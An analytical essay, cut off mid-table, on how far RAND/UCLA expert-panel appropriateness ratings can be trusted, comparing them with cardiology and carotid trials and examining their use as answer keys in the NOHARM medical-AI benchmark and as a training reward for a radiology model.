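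Fitch and colleagues call the moderator the most important person in the process. The moderator speaks to each panelist between the rounds and decides which scenarios most need discussion, and the manual gives no firm rules for choosing them. A moderator who spent the morning on scenarios where the first ratings for surgery seemed too high to them could affect the second ratings without giving an opinion.

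In the study by Carpenter and colleagues, facilitators followed a written protocol, and differences between groups accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in how far people changed their ratings. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure is based on average changes over 64 scenarios, so it would not show whether a facilitator had swayed a group on one of them.

Discussion did not remove the differences between professions either. Participants' second ratings moved toward the group's median by about 0.3 points for each point that their first ratings had differed from it. But mental health professionals also became slightly more favourable to cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. Together, these changes would reduce the original 1.2-point gap only to about 1.0.

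### Patients on the panel

Many panels include only doctors, but there is a good case for including patients, because an appropriateness rating weighs outcomes such as pain and anxiety against each other. Although a cardiologist knows more about how often a stent relieves angina, a patient may be a better judge of how much that relief matters.

The panel in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* was an exception, because five of its 14 members represented patients. The others included investigators, ethics experts, a regulator and two people from the pharmaceutical industry. An item counted as uncertain if more than four panelists rated it outside the median's third of the scale, so the five patient representatives together could make any item uncertain. However, they were rating advice on informed consent, and patients might find it harder to rate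 hundreds of combinations of artery disease and test results.

Patients have much less influence when there are fewer of them on the panel. The spinal cord study reserved at least one place in five for people with lived experience, which would be two places on a nine-member panel. Under the classic rule, two patients could not create disagreement unless a doctor rated the same way they did.

Organisers might instead tell the doctors what patients want. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* tested this with panels that had already rated spinal manipulation and mobilisation (a gentler technique) for chronic back and neck pain. The panelists rated the treatments again after presentations on patients' preferences and costs, and very little changed. In one set of 450 back pain scenarios, the number rated with agreement rose from 80 to 177, but the researchers attributed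 none of the rise to the presentations. The experiment did not test whether patients themselves would have given different ratings.

### What an AI evaluator should publish

Fitch and colleagues draw a clear conclusion from the specialty studies. They write that a panel's criteria alone "cannot be considered as a 'gold standard'" when doctors decide on treatment, and describe them as a starting point for discussing a particular patient. An evaluator who uses the same criteria to score a chatbot should give readers enough information to see whose judgment the score represents:

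- each rater's specialty, country and type of practice, and whether they perform the procedure they rated
- who nominated the raters, how many people declined, and who made the final choice
- financial interests, including whether raters are paid for each procedure
- who moderated the discussion and how they chose the scenarios to discuss
- the individual ratings, with names removed but specialties attached

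The evaluator should also score the model separately against different groups of raters. Suppose a model's advice on angioplasty matches the cardiologists' labels in 88% of cases and the surgeons' in 74%. Its score against the combined panel might be 82%, an apparent error rate of 18%. The separate scores would show that in some of those errors the model's advice matched the cardiologists' labels. If the two scores were nearly the same, a reader could worry less about the balance between those specialties.

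Evaluators can compare a model with each group's ratings only if the panel includes those groups. Wu and colleagues relied on academic specialists, so an evaluator can't use their ratings to score a model against primary care doctors' views. Small groups are also a problem, because one surgeon's rating can change the median of three. If a panel has only one cardiologist who does not place stents, publishing ratings by specialty would identify that person. The evaluator could instead group raters by whether they perform the procedure, which would protect anonymity and still show the difference that the studies most consistently find.

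## How panel ratings compare with clinical trials

Comparing panels with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all share, but a randomised trial might. A trial can test a rating only if its patients resemble those in the panel's scenario and its investigators measured the benefits the panelists had in mind.

### Carotid surgery, rated before the trials

The most favourable result for panel ratings comes from carotid endarterectomy, an operation on narrowed neck arteries that is meant to prevent strokes but sometimes causes them. When a RAND panel rated it in 1984, the panelists had only one randomised trial to draw on. Fitch and colleagues count six more over the next 14 years. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998) compared the 1984 ratings with the later trial results. The trials confirmed the ratings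 for 44 indications, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none.

This was a real test of the panel's ratings, because the panelists could not have known the results and the trials did not all favour surgery. Among people who had already had symptoms, the European trial's 1991 results favoured surgery for severe narrowing (70% to 99%) but not for mild narrowing (below 30%). A panel biased towards surgery would probably have rated some cases incorrectly.

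But about 70% of the operations were on patients in rows that no trial had settled, so the panel's ratings of them remain untested. An evaluator most needs a panel for these rows. The panel's success elsewhere is some reason to trust the remaining ratings. However, trials tend to address fairly simple questions, such as whether surgery helps people with a severe narrowing and recent symptoms, and the panelists may also have found those rows easier to rate.

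The number 44 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 44 ratings had been independent tests, finding no errors would rule out an error rate above about 7%, with 95% confidence. But one trial can test many similar ratings. If the six trials are the independent tests, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%, because a panel that is right 61% of the time would still get all six right about once in 20 attempts. Deciding which trial result applied to which rating also took judgment, and Chassin and Park had both helped to develop the method.

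Even when trials confirm a panel's rating of an operation as appropriate, the rating holds only if the surgeon's complication rate is low enough. *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy* (Winslow, Solomon and colleagues, 1991) reported that 9.8% of patients died within 30 days of the operation or left hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. It concluded that at this rate the risks would almost certainly outweigh the benefits, even for an appropriate indication.

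The Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study (1995), one of the six trials, shows why. About 2.3% of its surgical patients had a stroke or died around the time of the operation. The estimated five-year risk, including those early events, was 5.1% with surgery and 11.0% without it. If the complication rate had been 9.8%, the risk with surgery would have been about 12.6% (5.1 − 2.3 + 9.8), and the operation would have done more harm than good. The comparison is rough because Winslow's patients included people with symptoms, who face higher surgical risks. Halm (2007), in *Sydenham Society*, describes a later study in which judgments about the operation depended on the complication rate considered acceptable.

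### Did patients do better when doctors followed the ratings?

Most panel ratings have no later trial to confirm them, so researchers have compared outcomes for patients whose treatment matched the ratings with outcomes for those whose treatment did not. In *Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization*, Kravitz, Laouri and colleagues (1995) identified 671 patients at six hospitals who had undergone coronary angiography and who, by a panel's criteria, needed bypass surgery or a stent or similar procedure. Of those who had either treatment within a year, 9% died, compared with 16% of those who had neither. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for social and clinical risk factors. Fitch and colleagues add that the treated patients reported less angina.

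Hemingway and colleagues reported a similar study from London in 2001. Of the patients for whom a panel had rated bypass surgery appropriate, about a quarter received only medication. They were roughly four times as likely to die or have a heart attack as those who had the operation.

Doctors and patients chose the treatment in both studies, and they may have had good reasons to avoid surgery. A surgeon might turn down someone with advanced cancer or failing kidneys, and that person would be more likely to die whether or not the surgeon operated. An invented example shows that this could produce the whole of the gap that Kravitz and colleagues found, even if the procedure did nothing:

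| | Share who are frail | Deaths among the frail | Deaths among the rest | Overall deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the procedure | 12.5% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| Did not have it | 41.7% | 30% | 6% | 16% |

Statistical adjustment removes this bias only to the extent that the researchers measured frailty. Timing could add to the bias, because patients who died soon after angiography had no chance to receive a procedure, and a simple comparison would count their deaths in the medication group.

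The London study found a fourfold difference, but early randomised trials of bypass surgery found a much smaller benefit, so part of the gap probably came from differences between the patients. These studies are consistent with the panels having been right, and opposite results would have been a reason to doubt the panels, but the studies can't replace a trial.

An outcome can also be the wrong measure of whether a rating was correct. I.M. Matters' *Appropriate use criteria for diagnostic catheterization may not be reliable* (2015) describes a study of 48,336 elective coronary angiographies in Ontario. Doctors found obstructive disease in 52.9% of the patients whose test was rated appropriate and in 30.9% of those whose test was rated inappropriate. The researchers pointed out that finding disease in the second group does not mean those tests should have been done. A test that finds healthy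 arteries can be more useful than one that finds disease if it spares someone years of unnecessary medication.

### Stents and the cardiologists' criteria

Stents for stable angina are the obvious case for checking whether experts and trials conflict, because cardiologists implanted them in large numbers and several trials of them had disappointing results. Four trials are most relevant to this comparison.

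The COURAGE trial compared a stent plus medication with medication alone. MDedge reports that the trial enrolled 2,287 people with a narrowing of at least 70% in a major artery, plus either classic angina or objective evidence of ischaemia. The trial report, *Optimal medical therapy with or without PCI for stable coronary disease*, gives heart attack rates of 13.2% with stents and 12.3% without. Critics suspected that doctors had seen the angiograms and sent the most severe cases straight to a procedure. The review *Revascularization and Medical Therapy for Chronic Coronary Syndromes* explains that the ISCHEMIA investigators therefore randomised patients before angiography.

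ORBITA and ORBITA-2 were smaller, but patients did not know whether they had received a stent. The placebo groups were sedated and had a catheter inserted without receiving a stent.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COURAGE (2007) | 2,287 with stable disease | Stent and medication, or medication alone, for a mean of 4.6 years | No reduction in deaths or heart attacks |
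| ORBITA (2017) | 200 with one narrowed artery, after six weeks of intensive adjustment of their medication | Stent or placebo procedure, for six weeks | No significant gain in exercise time |
| ISCHEMIA (2020) | 5,179 with moderate or severe ischaemia | Early procedures or medication first, for a median of 3.2 years | No reduction in deaths or major cardiac events, but less angina |
| ORBITA-2 (2023) | 301 with angina who had stopped their angina drugs | Stent or placebo procedure, for 12 weeks | Less angina with a stent |

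*Appropriate Use Criteria for Coronary Revascularization* (Patel, Calhoon and colleagues, 2017) contains the panel ratings to compare with these trials. The American cardiologists issued their first coronary criteria in 2009, two years after COURAGE, so none of their ratings could have predicted its results. The 2017 ratings were published before the results of the other three trials.

The panel's stent ratings below are for a patient with one narrowed artery and an intermediate- or high-risk stress test result. The narrowing is not near the start of either the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart, or a dominant left circumflex artery.

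| Patient | Median rating | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 4 | May be appropriate |
| Symptoms, no angina drug | 5 | May be appropriate |
| Symptoms despite one angina drug | 6 | May be appropriate |
| Symptoms despite two or more | 8 | Appropriate |

The man with angina would be in the bottom row if he has this pattern of disease and takes two angina drugs. COURAGE and ISCHEMIA suggest that a stent would not lengthen his life, but the panelists were rating a treatment for chest pain, so the trials' survival results do not contradict their rating of 8. Patel and colleagues define benefit as better survival or better health, including symptoms and quality of life. Their paper also reproduces a guideline table that classes stents as harmful for this pattern of disease when the aim is to improve survival.

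### Do the labels pick out the patients who feel better?

Bradley, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Validation of the Appropriate Use Criteria for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, matched 1,987 patients from the COURAGE trial to the 2012 version of the criteria. The procedure was rated appropriate for 1,334 patients, uncertain for 551 and inappropriate for 102. Within each group, the researchers compared patients randomised to a stent with those randomised to medication alone, which avoids the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to treat.

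Stents made no significant difference to deaths or heart attacks in any group. In the appropriate group, patients with stents had better scores on a 0-to-100 angina questionnaire after one month than patients without them. They averaged 80 against 75 for angina frequency, and 68 against 60 for quality of life. The uncertain and inappropriate groups showed no such gain during the first year.

Bradley and colleagues concluded that the results support the criteria. This conclusion is fair for the "appropriate" label, but the "inappropriate" group was too small to show much. With about 51 patients in each arm and a similar spread of scores, a true five-point gain would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. The lack of a significant gain is therefore weak evidence that these patients would not have benefited. The American College of Cardiology's *Validation of the Appropriate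 Use Criteria for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2015), a commentary on the analysis, adds that COURAGE had narrow entry criteria and used bare metal stents, which drug-coated stents have since replaced.

The ISCHEMIA trial provides a better test. Slater, Maron and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Appropriate Use Criteria for Coronary Revascularization*, matched 1,833 of its participants to 36 of the cardiologists' scenarios and compared their health after a year. Results favoured early procedures in most scenarios. Among patients who had symptoms at the start, the odds of a better angina score were 2.26 times as high with early procedures. For those without symptoms, the odds were only 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who took no angina drugs also gained less from early procedures.

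The panel correctly gave higher ratings for symptoms and for failed drug treatment, the two factors that mattered most. It also gave higher ratings for more extensive disease. For example, if the narrowing is near the start of the left anterior descending artery, the rating for a patient on one drug rises from 6 to 7 and the label changes to "appropriate". Slater and colleagues found that neither narrowing there nor the number of diseased arteries identified patients who felt better after a procedure. They suggest future criteria could use fewer patient characteristics.

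This does not quite show that the panel was wrong about anatomy. The 1,833 participants were spread over 36 scenarios, an average of about 51 per scenario, or 25 in each arm. Slater and colleagues used a statistical model that pulls the estimates for such small groups towards the average, which makes them more stable but can also hide real differences. The panelists may also have been considering long-term survival, although differences in deaths and other clinical events were minimal.

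### The closest cases to a contradiction

The rating for patients without symptoms is harder to defend. These patients have no angina to relieve, so the case for a stent depends on preventing heart attacks or deaths, and ISCHEMIA found no such benefit overall. In *Potential Association of the ISCHEMIA Trial With the Appropriate Use Criteria Ratings*, Malik, Spertus and colleagues (2020) examined what would happen if the criteria reflected this finding. They relabeled stents as "rarely appropriate" for patients without symptoms, except those with a weakened heart or left main disease.

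Healio's *Updating appropriate use criteria, enforcing False Claims Act may reduce inappropriate PCI* (2020) reports that, among 352,376 American patients, the share of stents labeled "rarely appropriate" rose from 3.3% to 22.3%. The trial mainly settled cases on which the panel had been undecided and changed very few of its confident ratings. Of the 45,442 procedures that changed label, only 0.03% (about 14) had previously been "appropriate". Half had been "may be appropriate", and nearly all the others had no label, often because a stress test was missing. The share labeled "appropriate" fell from 56.2% to 50.8%, almost entirely because the researchers could now label more patients.

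ISCHEMIA casts more doubt on one confident rating, the 7 (appropriate) that the 2017 panel gave bypass surgery for patients without symptoms who have three diseased arteries of low complexity, no diabetes and an intermediate- or high-risk stress test. The rating is worth reviewing, but the trial did not refute it, because its early procedures included both stents and bypass surgery and few of its patients would have matched this description exactly.

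ORBITA fairly closely matches another scenario that the panel rated confidently. Its patients had one narrowed artery and most took several angina drugs, and the panel rated a stent 8 for such patients. After six weeks, those with a stent could exercise only 16.6 seconds longer than the placebo group, and their angina had not improved significantly more either. But the confidence interval for exercise time ran from about 9 seconds worse to 42 seconds better, so ORBITA did not exclude the 30-second gain it was designed to detect. Many of its patients also had little angina left once their medication had been adjusted, unlike patients whose drugs have failed.

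In ORBITA-2, stents clearly relieved angina in patients who took no angina drugs, a group for whom the panel had rated stenting only 5. The placebo patients also took no angina drugs, whereas a cardiologist would normally offer drugs before a stent. The rating of 5 may mean only that it is sensible to try these first. This could explain why the two placebo-controlled trials seem to reverse the panel's order, in which the case for a stent grows stronger as more drugs fail. ORBITA-2 supports the claim that stents relieve angina, but it does not show that they should come before medication.

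### Breast cancer transplants and knee surgery

Critics of expert opinion often cite two other treatments, but neither is a clean case of a trial contradicting a panel.

In the 1990s, many specialists hoped that high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant would cure advanced breast cancer. Doctors collected a woman's own blood-forming cells, gave her chemotherapy at doses high enough to destroy her bone marrow, and then returned the cells to restore it. In a trial that Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in 2000, 199 women whose metastatic cancer had responded to initial chemotherapy received either this treatment or conventional treatment. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the conventional group were alive.

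Gale and colleagues published a Delphi panel's ratings of the treatment in the same year. Specialists' enthusiasm for the treatment doesn't show how the panel rated it. The trial would count against the panel's ratings only if the panelists had rated a transplant appropriate for women with this stage of cancer and this response to chemotherapy. Investigators had also presented early results from several transplant trials in 1999, so ratings published in 2000 are a poor test of whether a panel can predict trial results.

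The knee operation trims a worn and torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint, through small incisions. In a Finnish trial reported by Sihvonen and colleagues in 2013, 146 people aged 35 to 65 with a degenerative tear but no osteoarthritis had either the real operation or a sham one. After a year, the real operation had helped no more than the sham.

A European consensus on these tears followed in 2016, and Beaufils and colleagues list it among their society's projects. It advised against surgery as the first treatment but kept it as an option when other treatment had failed. This advice is in some tension with the trial, whose patients had already tried other treatment. The case suggests that specialists may give a good trial less weight than it deserves. However, the experts voted on general statements and already knew the trial's result, so this is not a case of a trial overturning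 their prediction.

Beaufils and colleagues say practice lags behind trials because of surgeons' preferences, pressure from society, the way each country pays for care, and "probably a certain distrust" of scientific data. They also say that a subject with plenty of strong evidence does not need a consensus.

### Why experts and trials can come apart

Experts often learn what a treatment does by seeing how their patients do afterward. But people tend to seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve without treatment, and the experience of having a procedure can also make them feel better. A cardiologist can see that a man's angina has improved after a stent, but not how he would have felt after a placebo procedure.

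Early trials did not solve this problem, because patients knew which treatment they had received. The American College of Cardiology's *Angioplasty Compared to Medicine* (2010) summarises one that compared balloon angioplasty with medication in 212 people. After six months, 64% of the angioplasty group had no angina, against 46% of the medication group. The angioplasty group's exercise time had also improved by 1.6 minutes more, nearly six times the difference in ORBITA. The placebo effect could explain much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the trials also differed in their drugs, length and techniques.

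A panel cannot correct for this by discussion. If all nine members have watched patients improve after a procedure, they will tend to agree that it works, and a second panel will probably agree with them. Good agreement between panels therefore doesn't show that a procedure works when its main benefit is that patients feel better and nobody has run a placebo-controlled trial.

Ratings also go out of date. Modest (2001) raised this objection to the London study in *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, arguing that recommendations for surgery still came largely from data collected in the 1970s and early 1980s, before doctors used drugs aggressively to treat ischaemia and lower cholesterol. If the drugs have improved since the trials, the advantage of surgery over drugs may have shrunk. Old ratings can also underrate a procedure. Fitch and colleagues note that new instruments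 can make a procedure safe for patients for whom it was once too risky.

After the carotid trials, researchers asked a new panel to rate the operation from scratch. *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy* (2003) describes a list of 1,557 indications and reports that the national rate of surgery had doubled since the trials were published. An evaluator who scored advice against the 1984 ratings would have used a standard that predated nearly all the good evidence. Guidelines can also lag behind the evidence. *Stable Coronary Artery Disease*, a review written after the ISCHEMIA trial, found that recent data on stents and bypass surgery clearly conflicted with the European guidelines then in force.

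Sometimes a panel's rating only appears to conflict with a trial, because the trial's patients differ from those in the scenario. CRTonline's *Influential ISCHEMIA Trial Does Not Reflect Majority of SIHD Patients* reports on a registry of 388,212 Americans who had a stent for stable disease between 2017 and 2019, most of whom would not have met ISCHEMIA's entry criteria. A doctor could reasonably hesitate to apply the trial's result to all of them, but a difference between patients matters only if it would change the treatment's effect. For example, ISCHEMIA required at least moderate ischaemia, but patients with milder ischaemia are unlikely to benefit more from a stent.

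### The case for extrapolating

Defenders of panels reasonably object to simply replacing ratings with trial results, because a trial measures an average effect. If a procedure helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, a trial of everyone will show no average effect, and a rule based on that result would deny the procedure to those it helps. A panel can avoid this by rating the two groups separately.

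ISCHEMIA partly supports this reply. Its overall result on angina hid a large difference between people with and without symptoms at the start, and the panel had already rated these two groups differently. The reply is weaker for the panel's distinctions based on anatomy, because the same data did not support them for patients' health after a year. A rating that one group will benefit more than another is a prediction, and once a trial has tested it reasonably well, it should be judged by the trial's result.

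Extending a trial's results to similar patients is also different from overruling them. The 1984 carotid panel had almost no trials to work from, so its members had to rely on weaker evidence. A panel that meets after a large trial needs a specific reason to expect a different result for a particular indication, such as a higher risk of stroke or a failed drug treatment. A general claim that one's patients are different is not enough, because a doctor could make it about any trial.

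### When a trial should override a panel's label

A trial should override a label when it meets four conditions:

- its patients fit the scenario, or there is no good reason to expect patients in the scenario to respond differently
- it compared the same options that the panel was weighing
- it measured the benefit on which the label depends, with a placebo procedure if that benefit is mainly how patients feel
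- its result is precise enough to exclude a benefit worth having

The last condition depends on the unstated margin in the definition of "appropriate". To overturn that label, a trial should show that expected benefit minus expected harm is below the margin *m*, even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Panelists don't usually state their margin, so organisers could ask them at the meeting what trial result would change their rating, and record the answer before any such trial results are available.

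| 2017 label | Trial | Should the trial override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stent, one narrowed artery, no symptoms: may be appropriate (4) | ISCHEMIA | Yes. The label depended on preventing deaths and heart attacks, and should become "rarely appropriate" with the usual exceptions. |
| Stent, symptoms despite two drugs: appropriate (8) | COURAGE and ISCHEMIA, on survival | No. The label depends on relief of symptoms. |
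| The same | ORBITA | No. The result was too imprecise, and many patients had little angina left. |
| Stent, symptoms and no drugs: may be appropriate (5) | ORBITA-2 | No. The alternative was a placebo without angina drugs, and the panel would expect doctors to try the drugs. |
| Bypass, three diseased arteries, no symptoms: appropriate (7) | ISCHEMIA | Not on its own. A panel should rate the row again. |

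When a trial meets only some of the conditions, an evaluator should set the label aside until a panel has reconsidered it, since a chatbot that disagrees with the label may be relying on better evidence. To do this, the evaluator needs to know the date of every label and search for trials published since. Suppose a man with one narrowed artery and no symptoms asks about a stent, and a chatbot cites ISCHEMIA in advising him against it. The 2017 label, "may be appropriate", gives the evaluator no firm answer to mark the chatbot against, but the advice is right and should get full credit.

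## How panel ratings are used to score and train medical AI

A benchmark for medical AI needs an answer key, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Delphi technique as one way to produce it. The clearest example of a benchmark that uses RAND/UCLA ratings for this purpose is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), built by Wu and colleagues. Its latest version tests 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering.

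### From a consultation to a list of rated actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist reads the chart and replies. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 exchanges and picked 149 candidates, changing details such as exact ages and test values to keep the patients anonymous. Specialists then reviewed the cases and the recommended care, and made small corrections or additions in 61% of the cases. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Each case has ten variations that should not alter the advice, which makes 1,100 tasks in total.

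Wu and colleagues asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions for each case, whereas a RAND team would write its own list of scenarios to rate. The models produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged the duplicates with help from two models, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. The bad suggestions are useful because a benchmark can detect a harmful recommendation only if that action is on the list.

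Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. They answered RAND's question about whether expected benefit exceeds expected harm, and they ignored cost. But the scale also measures how much harm a mistake could do, using definitions from the World Health Organization:

| Rating | Verdict | Potential harm |
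|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if omitted |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if omitted |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if omitted |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if done |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if done |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if done |

An action counts as severe only if all three raters put it in that tier. Otherwise it drops to the next tier down.

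The scale used in NOHARM merges appropriateness and necessity, which RAND panels rate in separate rounds. A good answer has to include every action rated 7 or more, so "appropriate" comes close to meaning "necessary".

### From an answer to a score

The model under test reads the case and writes a plan in prose. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public page where developers can submit a model, requires at least 50 characters of text but no particular structure. The page lists an estimated cost of $125 to $400 for a full run of a large model.

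An autograder, which is a language model that matches a free-text answer to a list of rated actions, decides whether the plan covers each action fully, partly or not at all. A second model checks the matches. The score then combines two quantities. **Precision** is the share of the plan's matched actions that the raters considered appropriate, and **recall** is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe actions have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Partial matches earn half credit, and uncertain actions have a reduced weight. The final figure is

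F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by recommending everything on the list or by making one safe suggestion.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of models hardly changed when they tried nearby values. This stability is a sensible basis for a leaderboard, but it isn't evidence that a severe omission is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

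The autograder was checked against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Its average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between the physicians themselves, and using a different model as the autograder made little difference. A model can evidently do the matching about as well as a physician, but this doesn't validate the ratings themselves.

### What the models and physicians scored

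Depending on the model, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a control that recommended nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. That control can only make errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must include an action whose omission all three raters considered severely harmful.

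PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported a slightly lower maximum for an earlier version of the benchmark, with severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases across 31 models. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the increase doesn't mean that AI advice has become worse.

The clinical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models. In July 2026, the vendor Doximity advertised its product's first-place ranking in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). But Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in error rates among the clinical tools. With 100 separate cases, a measured error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. Testing several versions of each case narrows this range only a little, because a model tends to score similarly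 on all of them.

In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, the 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They did two cases with ordinary reference sources but no AI, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same autograder scored their plans. AI assistance raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

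The chat transcripts help explain why. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have raised the plans' scores above the assistant's.

The calculation probably overstates what patients would gain. Adding appropriate actions always raises recall, and a physician who leaves out a reasonable but minor suggestion loses points whether or not the omission affects the patient. The raters also ignored the cost of extra care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 200-case comparison in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. Wu and colleagues reply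 that many wasteful actions are rated uncertain, which lowers precision slightly.

### Why 95.5% concordance does not predict a second panel

NOHARM uses RAND's scale without most of RAND's procedure. A full panel has at least seven members, who work from a shared evidence review and meet between two rounds of ratings. Wu and colleagues had three raters per action and report no meeting or second round. The raters therefore had no chance to discover whether one of them had misread an action or pictured a different patient. The classic test for disagreement needs three ratings at each end of the scale, so it can't work with three people. Wu and colleagues therefore called an action concordant if its three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9.

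By this measure, the raters were concordant on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure measures agreement between individual raters and does not test agreement between panels.

The figure also covers a favourable selection of actions and leaves out the uncertain ones, where you would expect the most disagreement. Some of the remaining actions were easy to rate because the models had been asked to supply bad ideas. In the paper's simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, one of the inappropriate actions is prescribing an opioid for pain. A new panel would surely reject that too, but good models will also avoid it, so the difference between two good models depends more on the less obvious actions.

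Raters can disagree in ways that affect the score and still fall within the three-point range. Ratings of 6, 7 and 8 count as concordant, even though one rater thought the action uncertain and the other two thought it appropriate. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also count as concordant, even though each rater chose a different harm tier.

If nine in ten specialists would rate an action 9 and the rest would rate it 8, any three of them would be concordant. But all three would choose 9 only 73% of the time (0.9³), so two separate groups would agree on whether the action is severe only about 60% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). When they disagreed, the action's weight would be 24 under one group's ratings and 8 under the other's.

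A direct check would have three new physicians rate a sample of the cases. Twenty cases contain about 850 actions, which would take each rater four to six hours at the speed of a typical RAND panelist.

### The authors' defence

Wu and colleagues accept that the ratings are subjective and that judgments of severe harm are "inherently noisy". They defend RAND/UCLA ratings as a critical standard for evaluating decisions about patient care, citing the high concordance. They required unanimity for the severe tier so that no single rater could classify an error as severe.

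Their stronger defence is that penalising long answers or excluding whole categories of action, such as medication or counselling, barely changed the models' ranking. Autograders based on Claude and Gemini also gave OpenAI's models the highest marks, which is some evidence that graders were not simply favouring their own company's style. But all these checks kept the same raters, so if academic specialists tend to favour more testing than other doctors do, models that recommend many tests would have kept their advantage throughout.

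The absolute rates need more caution, and Wu and colleagues say readers should not treat them as rates of real clinical events. The raters mostly worked in academic medical centres. The cases were puzzling but not urgent, and the models couldn't ask questions or see images. The autograder often recorded an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a specialist may reasonably leave to the doctor who asked for advice.

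Wu and colleagues also ask what AI advice should be compared with, since specialists are scarce and doing nothing can be harmful. This is a fair question for anyone who wants AI advice to be perfect, but the 37% figure for doing nothing is only a partial answer. It depends on the same ratings, and a primary care doctor who gets no reply will usually do something.

### How the score treats "defer and recheck"

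Suppose the man with angina were a NOHARM case. In this invented version, the raters give an 8 to continuing his tablets with a review in six months, and all three give a 9 to telling him which symptoms should bring him back sooner. A model recommends both actions and does not recommend a stent now. Its score depends on how the raters judged the stent:

| Rating of a stent now | Result of leaving it out | F1 |
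|---|---|---|
| 2 | No error | 1.00 |
| 5 | No error | 1.00 |
| 7 | Mild omission | 0.98 |
| 8 | Moderate omission | 0.89 |

In the last row, recall is (8 + 24) / (8 + 24 + 8), or 0.80, and precision is 1. The model loses points even though the raters also thought waiting was appropriate. A RAND panel might well call the stent "appropriate but not necessary" for this man, which would make either stenting or waiting reasonable.

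NOHARM partly addresses this problem by letting raters mark two actions as equivalent alternatives, so that a model choosing either one avoids the penalty. If nobody marks them, a plan that recommends both the stent now and waiting six months could score 1.00, even though no doctor could follow it.

An answer that says only that it is reasonable to defer the stent would score much lower. The autograder might give half credit for the review, because the answer contains no date, and none for the warning symptoms. Recall would be 4/32 and F1 would be 0.22, although the same judgment earned 1.00 in the longer plan. Part of this penalty is fair, because the answer gives no trigger for reconsidering. But a reader who saw only the score could think the model was wrong about the stent.

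If the man had serious left main disease, the raters might give the procedure a 9 and waiting a 1. A model that advised waiting would then be penalised twice, for a severe error of omission and a severe error of commission.

The list may favour action because tests, drugs and referrals are easy to write as separate items, while waiting appears only if someone writes it in as a follow-up plan. If "continue and review" were missing from the list, a model could lose points for not recommending a stent but gain none for explaining why the stent should wait.

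### Radiology ratings as a reward

Evaluators use panel labels to score models, and developers can also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, trained a model this way using the American College of Radiology's ratings of how appropriate different scans are.

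The researchers took 30 of the college's 257 topics and extracted about 1,800 combinations of condition, patient variant and procedure. Each combination had a label of "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate", along with the experts' written reasons. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 70% of the combinations and tested it on the rest. The model wrote six answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the six.

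The simplest reward gave credit for the correct label and for putting the answer in the required format. Another version kept this reward but also gave the model summaries of the studies that the radiologists had cited. Tziakouri and Menolascina then tried two ways of rewarding the reasoning. In one, a second language model marked it against the experts' reasons. The other multiplied two numbers:

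reward = (1 if the label is correct, otherwise 0) × similarity to the experts' reasons

A program calculates the similarity by matching each expert reason to the sentence in the model's answer that is closest in meaning, then averaging the results. An answer with the wrong label scores zero, even if its reasoning is good.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last column covers four conditions not used in training, with the radiologists' own citations as evidence.

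| Model | Test questions on the 30 conditions | Four new conditions |
|---|---|---|
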